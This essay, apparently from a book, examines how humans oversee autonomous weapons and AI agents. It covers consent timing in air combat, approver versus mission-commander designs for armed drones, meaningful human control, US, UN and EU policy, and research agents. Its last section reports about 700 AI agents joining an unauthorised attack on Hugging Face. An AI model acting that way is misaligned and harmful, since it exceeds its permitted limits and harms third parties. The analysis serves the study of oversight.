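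Pilots accept being overruled by automatic ground-collision avoidance for reasons that have little to do with speed. They never want to hit the ground by accident, so the system doesn't have to infer their goal. It takes control for only a few seconds, and a mistaken activation usually just spoils a manoeuvre, although an unwanted climb could expose the aircraft to air-defence fire. An automatic shot has almost none of these advantages. The system has to identify the other aircraft, other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes, and a missile hit can't be undone. Ground-collision avoidance can also wait until the last moment because the ground stays where the map shows it, whereas an enemy may fire during that wait.

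### What five seconds cost

Suppose two fighters fly toward each other at 300 metres per second each, so they close at 600 metres per second. One is a machine that needs its operator's approval before it fires. If the operator takes five seconds to respond, the aircraft will be three kilometres closer. An enemy that needs no approval can use those five seconds to turn away or fire first.

Part of the delay comes from the equipment. Scharre shows that a 12-kilobyte picture can be enough to recognise a military vehicle, and says a 56K modem of the 1990s could send two such pictures per second. This looks too optimistic, because 12 kilobytes is 96 kilobits, and the modem would need about 1.7 seconds to send that. That delay alone amounts to a kilometre of flight. A better link would shorten it, but the operator would still need time to look at the picture and think.

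The table applies the same speed to Byrnes's five phases. The distances and decisions are invented for illustration.

| Phase | Distance when it begins | Time until the aircraft meet | What a person could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 120 km | 200 seconds | Where to search, and for what |
| Stalking | 60 km | 100 seconds | Whether to follow this aircraft |
| Closure | 18 km | 30 seconds | Whether the machine may attack it |
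| Capture | 3 km | 5 seconds | At most, whether to call off the attack |
| Kill | 1 km | 1.7 seconds | Nothing |

At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, a five-second consent step uses a twentieth of the remaining time if the aircraft are 60 kilometres apart, and all of it if they are three kilometres apart. In a chase from behind, the distance might shrink by only 50 metres per second, so the gap would close by 250 metres during the same step. If the closing speed in the nose-to-nose passes of 2023 was 1,200 miles per hour, a distance of 2,000 feet left just over a second, which is too short for anyone to give meaningful consent to a shot.

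The operator can avoid the three-kilometre loss by deciding earlier. At 18 kilometres, for example, the operator might permit an attack on one aircraft within the next 30 seconds, provided the target stays inside an agreed area and no other aircraft comes near. The machine then chooses when to attack. If a condition fails, it has to break off or request permission again.

This arrangement keeps a human decision about a particular target, but the operator makes it on poorer evidence. At 18 kilometres, the operator may see the target only as a radar track or a spot of heat. The operator also cannot take account of anything that happens in the last 30 seconds unless one of the conditions covers it. If the enemy pilot tries to surrender, the machine will continue unless somebody anticipated this and the software can recognise it.

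A crew can save still more time by setting limits before takeoff, but it gives up more control. An order to attack any jet that leaves a certain airfield in the next two hours covers aircraft that nobody has yet seen. The machine determines which aircraft fit the category that the person chose. In 2003, the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that a unit could shoot at in self-defence.

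Byrnes's rule that a machine must get consent before killing a person has the same difficulty, because the machine must detect whether anyone is on board. The converted F-16s at Eglin carry a pilot even when the AI is flying, and an opponent could hardly tell from their shape or movements which is in control. Under his rule, a machine would have to request consent before attacking any aircraft it could not confirm was empty, or risk killing someone without it.

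Engineers can at least make a machine keep to some limits. Tinker Air Force Base's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in April 2026 the X-62A programme also tested safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding operating limits set by its users. Such rules work well for a boundary on a map or a minimum height, because the aircraft can measure both. It is much harder to write a rule against attacking anyone who is trying to surrender, although that rule may matter more.

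Making decisions before the flight can also change who makes them. If the fighter pilot sets the limits for that day's mission and can change them in flight, the machine acts quickly on the pilot's judgment, much as it did in the British Cognitive Cockpit scheme. But when a headquarters loads the same limits into every aircraft, the pilot may have no more say over whether to fire than a Predator crew has over where a camera points when a general is steering it.

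## Designing human oversight of autonomous systems

Whether the pilot or a headquarters sets a fighter's limits is one of the many choices that make up human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people watch, correct and answer for a system that acts by itself. Blair and Helms's contrast is too broad to settle them all together, but a designer can turn it into questions about each decision that the system makes or influences:

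- Who sets the goal?
- What can the person see?
- How much time does the person have?
- Which responses are open to the person?
- Does the person stay practised?
- Does the blame match the person's power?

The answers can differ between decisions. The same pilot may have ample control over a drone's route and almost none over its use of weapons. The answers also depend on one another. A detailed picture does not help somebody who has five seconds to study it, and by Ashby's law a person with only two buttons cannot supply a plan of their own, however much time they have.

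### One valley, two designs

Suppose rockets are hitting a town, and an air force sends twelve armed drones to find the launchers in a nearby valley. Each drone needs permission ten times an hour to fly lower, follow a vehicle or attack one. In one design, all 120 requests go to a single approver, who has 30 seconds for each. Checking a request properly takes three minutes, because the approver has to look at the original pictures and call nearby troops. The approver can therefore properly check 20 requests an hour, or one in six.

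Suppose also that 12 of the 120 requests are mistaken, for example because the software has labelled a farm trailer as a launcher. An approver who checks 20 requests at random and approves the rest will find about two of the mistakes. An approver who looks at each request for 30 seconds, and spots a third of the mistakes, will find four and approve the other eight. Approvers could refuse every request they have no time to check, but this would stop most of the drones' work while the rockets keep falling, and headquarters would soon demand an explanation.

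Most requests are correct, so operators get into the habit of approving them. An operator who has spent an hour approving requests to fly lower is also poorly prepared to judge one that would kill somebody. If every drone runs the same software, several may make the same mistake about an object, such as a trailer, and the operator can easily take their repeated requests as independent confirmation. The log will show that a human approved every action, even if the operator did so out of habit or in error.

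The other design has a mission commander, who makes most of the decisions in advance. The drones may search and attack without further permission as long as they stay within the commander's limits:

- **Area:** the valley floor, but not the village or the road out of it.
- **Targets:** only a vehicle that a drone has seen firing a rocket in the past 15 minutes.
- **Duration:** two hours.
- **Stopping rules:** a drone breaks off and asks if it loses sight of the launcher, if another vehicle comes within 200 metres, or if two drones label the target differently. After three attacks, all the drones hold their fire until the commander has reviewed the results.

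Each exception still takes three minutes to check. If the commander's performance suffers when they are busy for more than 70 per cent of the hour, the level Cummings and Mitchell cite, there is time for 14 checks. The limits must therefore be set so that more than 100 of the 120 questions don't need the commander.

Mistakes among those 100 are the main danger of this design. If the software mistakes an exploding fuel tank for a rocket launch and rates the label as certain, the case never becomes an exception. The limits can also go out of date, for instance if families start leaving the village along the valley floor an hour into the mission. An enemy who works out the 200-metre rule can park a car beside every launcher, creating so many exceptions that the commander becomes an approver again or loosens the rule to get rid of them.

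The commander can partly remedy this by checking some routine cases too. Suppose the software is wrong in one routine case in twenty. Four random checks an hour have only about a 19 per cent chance of including a mistake, which is too slow for a two-hour mission. Sixty checks have a 95 per cent chance, but they take three hours. The commander's staff therefore have to do most of the checking before takeoff, on pictures from similar valleys, and use the checks in flight to find out whether conditions have changed.

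| Question | Approver | Mission commander |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Headquarters | The commander, within orders from above |
| What can the person see? | A label and a picture | The plan, the exceptions and a few routine cases |
| How much time is there? | 30 seconds per request | Planning time beforehand, then three minutes per exception |
| Which responses are open? | Approve or reject | Change any limit, decide an exception or recall the drones |
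| Does the person stay practised? | At approving, but not at investigating | Only with regular exercises, because odd cases give little sense of ordinary ones |
| Does blame match power? | No, because the approver answers for 120 decisions and can check 20 | Largely, if the commander wrote the limits and knew the test results |

The commander's design is clearly better for this mission, but combining it with the approver's would be better still. The limits can cover height and following, while the commander still decides on each attack. If only five of the 120 requests each hour are for attacks, checking them takes 15 minutes. The approver struggles largely because they must treat a change of height and a killing as the same kind of request.

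### What makes control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond such control. People who use the phrase have never agreed on a definition.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack a launcher, a drone must behave differently when children are there. Their second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it, and who understands both what it can do and that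 others may hold them responsible for its actions.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The approver in the valley can fail both, because the approvals follow the clock instead of the reasons for or against an attack, and the approver may have no idea how the software produces its labels. A commander who has written and tested the limits can meet both. (In the Patriot shoot-down of the F-18 in 2003, a human order released the missile, but the officer who gave it did not know that he was ordering a launch.)

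Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons but doesn't specify whose. A system may respond perfectly to a general's reasons and give its crew no say. Meaningful human control is therefore compatible with what Blair and Helms call the cybernetic view, as long as someone higher up understands the system and is accountable for it. A designer who wants to follow the capabilities view has to add a requirement that the system also respond to the crew's reasons.

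*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, turns meaningful human control into a rule for dividing work. People make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, but a machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo does this, because the crew chose the target before launch. A naval mine programmed to detonate at the sound of a certain kind of ship is a less clear case. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is closer to making the decision itself. The researchers leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

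The TNO researchers' definition also rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Taken literally, this would exclude a great deal of useful software. The researchers give the example of a program that only labels contacts as friendly or hostile, which influences whom people later attack. Nobody is likely to give up such programs, so a workable version of the rule would depend on whether the person relying on a label has the time and means to discover that it is wrong.

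Van Diggelen and colleagues add that people can exercise control at different times. They exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, when they have more time but less information, and real-time control when it arises. The best design will typically let people make as many decisions as possible in advance and leave room for last-minute changes. Control also involves many people. One analysis they cite lists 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack, with people making moral decisions throughout. By the last stage, most of what an approver is asked to approve has already been decided.

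### Patterns for dividing the work

The TNO researchers describe such arrangements using team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of how a team divides its tasks, who monitors whom, how tasks depend on one another and how the phases of the work follow each other. Engineers can compare patterns before they build anything. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) discuss three patterns and explain how people can lose control under each.

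A person who approves everything keeps every decision but may become overloaded. Instructing the machine beforehand and then leaving it alone reduces the person's workload, but the machine may have to improvise when it meets a case that the instructions do not settle. The remaining pattern gives the easy cases to the machine and the difficult ones to the person, but somebody has to tell them apart in advance. In the valley, the stopping rules serve this purpose, but they classify the mistaken fuel tank as an easy case when it is a difficult one.

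Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (2012), offer a check on whether a pattern treats the person fairly. Writing mainly about automated cars, they describe control in cybernetic terms, as a loop in which someone perceives a situation, then chooses and takes actions to keep it as they want it. They then relate control to ability, authority and responsibility, and argue that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.

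The valley's approver fails this test, having authority over 120 requests an hour and responsibility for all of them, but the ability to check only 20. A designer can restore the balance by sending fewer requests, adding approvers or moving responsibility to whoever decided on the rate. At three minutes per request, checking all 120 would take six approvers working nonstop, or nine if each is to be busy less than 70 per cent of the time. Modelling the person as part of a loop can therefore provide a strong argument against overloading that person.

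### An attempt at measurement

Designers need a way to measure whether human control is meaningful. Van den Bosch and colleagues tried three measures in a simulated hospital. In February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds, 21 volunteers with no medical background played physicians. In each round, 16 patients arrived, and each volunteer had to decide who would get the three intensive-care beds, who would get the six ward beds, and who would go home.

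All the volunteers first worked alone, then with a software agent in three designs that came in random order:

- In the advice design, the agent supplied data and a recommendation, and the volunteer decided.
- In the shared design, the volunteer and the agent divided the patients. The agent handed some back, for example when it could not clearly rank two of them.
- In the instructed design, the agent decided on all the patients by itself, according to guidelines and to values that the volunteer had stated earlier.

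The researchers asked the volunteers how much control they had felt. They counted how many decisions complied with ethical guidelines, as judged by a medical expert with more than 20 years' experience as an ambulance nurse. They also compared each volunteer's decisions with that person's stated views on whether age, sex, marital status and profession should matter.

Only 54 per cent of all decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest in the shared design, followed by the advice design, and was higher in both than among volunteers working alone. Compliance in the instructed design did not differ significantly from that of volunteers working alone. More simulated patients survived in the advice and shared designs than in the instructed one.

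The volunteers' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, though there may have been too few volunteers to detect a real difference. The result is still a reason for caution about evaluating oversight with questionnaires, because operators may feel equally in control of designs that produce quite different decisions. The volunteers did report a lighter moral burden when the agent decided for them, which might help an exhausted doctor but might also mean that people stop treating the decisions as their own.

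Scores for the comparison with stated values were close to zero in every design, even when volunteers worked alone, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone had made the agent act on their values. The researchers attribute this to their method, because they had asked people directly for their opinions instead of giving them situations in which to reveal them.

Even the measure that worked had a flaw, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A volunteer might put a severely ill but otherwise fit patient on the ward to save an intensive-care bed for somebody sicker. That decision could break the guidelines for the first patient but do more good overall, and the measure would count it as a loss of control.

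Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that prior control over agents contributes little to meaningful human control. That would count against the mission commander's design, but the experiment tested a very limited kind of instruction. The volunteers answered a few questions about the four social factors, and the researchers had already fixed the formula that turned symptoms, fitness and those answers into a decision. The formula sent a severely ill patient to the ward if the patient's other characteristics added up to anything below zero, even if an intensive-care bed was free. A fairer trial would let the volunteers set a limit, test the agent and change its instructions halfway through, none of which they could do in this experiment.

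### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how blame for accidents with automated systems falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what happened. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a collision to shield the driver from the full force. The moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the operator's expense.

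Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but only after the automation had left them with an unfamiliar problem at high altitude and confusing indications. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe an automated car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver becomes a scapegoat for a design that did not allow enough time to understand the situation.

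Elish's idea is a useful warning, but it does not excuse every operator. The Predator crew over Uruzgan in 2010 had hours to watch the convoy and could have reported their doubts, so their inaccurate reports were partly their own failure. One test is whether most competent people would have made the same mistake with the same display, time and orders. If so, the fault lies mainly with whoever arranged the work.

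Designers can make that question easier to answer. The valley's log records that the approver pressed a button 120 times. It should also record how long each request stayed on the screen, how many others were waiting and who set the rate. An inquiry could then see that the approver had 30 seconds for a three-minute check, and ask the person who set that rate why. Commanders might also hesitate to order such a rate if the log named them.

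### The American directive

No treaty specifically governs how people must control autonomous weapons, so national policies matter a great deal. The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This wording leans toward the capabilities view, because it concerns what a design lets people do. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the judgment of the commander who approved a mission may count in place of the judgment of the operator who carries it out. The approver with 30 seconds might satisfy the directive on paper. A separate requirement that the weapon perform suitably under realistic conditions gives the approver more protection, because testers who sent somebody 120 requests an hour would soon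 discover the problem.

That requirement may be about to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim of the revision, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any version that shortened testing or limited human judgment. The revision was due by 3 September and was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

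CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include both the drone that delivers the explosive and the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. This would help the person who approves strikes, because the drones cannot fire on their own but the software has already determined what counts as a launcher.

American targeting doctrine has moved toward letting AI initiate actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished revision of the doctrine from April 2026. The revision describes current systems in which a human initiates actions, and expects later ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since a human who approves an action that the AI initiated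 is still in the loop.

The Pentagon has also argued with a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, over who may set the limits. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response in February and March 2026 coercive and unprecedented. A supplier's limits can restrain a headquarters, but they also take the choice away from the crew.

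### The United Nations talks

In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In 2025, the chair of the convention's expert group asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The group's draft of that December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), implied that they could. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that closely resemble the mission commander's limits:

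- restrictions on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the system in time

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a machine-made transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said the report includes a requirement for control and human judgment. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

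The loss of predictability is probably the most serious for a mission commander, because limits on where and when a drone operates provide control only if the commander can foresee what it will do within them. In its August working paper on an earlier draft, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) treated the predictability requirement as one of two provisions that together put the legal ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The other prohibits autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

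Delegates also disagreed about how much "control" requires. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group, had urged them to use "human" with both "judgment" and "control". On the last day, Türkiye's delegation used the phrase "control and human judgment", which could be read as allowing a machine to do the controlling. According to a machine transcript from the United Nations, the delegation said the phrase does not require constant direct human control at every phase. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form.

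Whether such rules would cover the valley depends on how they define an autonomous weapon. The December draft defines it as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Before adoption, the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do. The drones would therefore count if they could also attack without the approver, but not if they always need the button, even if the approver presses it without looking. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category within which the system makes its own choice. The mission commander's "vehicles that have fired a rocket" is a category, so those drones would count as well.

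In November, the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

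The measures in the December draft favour the capabilities view for whoever sets the limits, because they give that person a goal to define, time to think and ways to stop. They do much less for an operator further down the chain. The draft recommends training and understandable displays, but not a minimum time for each decision. It also demands individual accountability, which could leave an overloaded approver in the moral crumple zone unless states hold the people who set the workload accountable.

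### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not protect anyone in the valley. But its Article 14 is unusually specific about what an overseer needs. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers do not have to approve each result, except in certain uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it.

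These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 is better than the American standard on what overseers can see and how they can respond, but it mixes the two views. It gives overseers real options, in line with the capabilities view, but the options are meant to prevent or reduce risks from a system whose purpose somebody else has chosen. A mission commander is also a safeguard but, unlike an overseer under Article 14, decides what the drones are for. Article 14's emphasis on reducing risk may be right for a hospital that buys diagnostic software, because the patients need protection more than the overseer needs discretion.

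### Agents that do research

The same questions arise when software companies give long tasks to AI agents. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents work under human direction, and people still set the research priorities.

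That division resembles the mission commander's design. People choose the questions, the agents do the experiments and the programming, and people step in when necessary. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

The figure comes from a company's report on its own product and covers only tasks that succeeded, but it does show that people did more than choose topics. The kind of help they gave matters more than how often they gave it. A researcher who restarts a stalled program is keeping the machine running, as a component would in the cybernetic view. One who notices that an experiment tests the wrong thing is using judgment that the agent lacked. If the share of tasks that need help falls, a company should want to know which kind of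 help has disappeared.

Setting priorities is not enough to keep agents within bounds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody can follow hundreds of agents step by step, so a research leader needs limits and stopping rules as much as the commander in the valley does.

Research is easier to oversee than the valley in one respect, because most results can wait. A team can hold off using an agent's finding until somebody has repeated the experiment, whereas a launcher may drive away in the meantime. The difficulty in research is the volume of results. If agents produce in an hour what a researcher needs a day to check, the people in charge will start to rely on summaries to choose the next priorities, and the agents may have written those summaries too.
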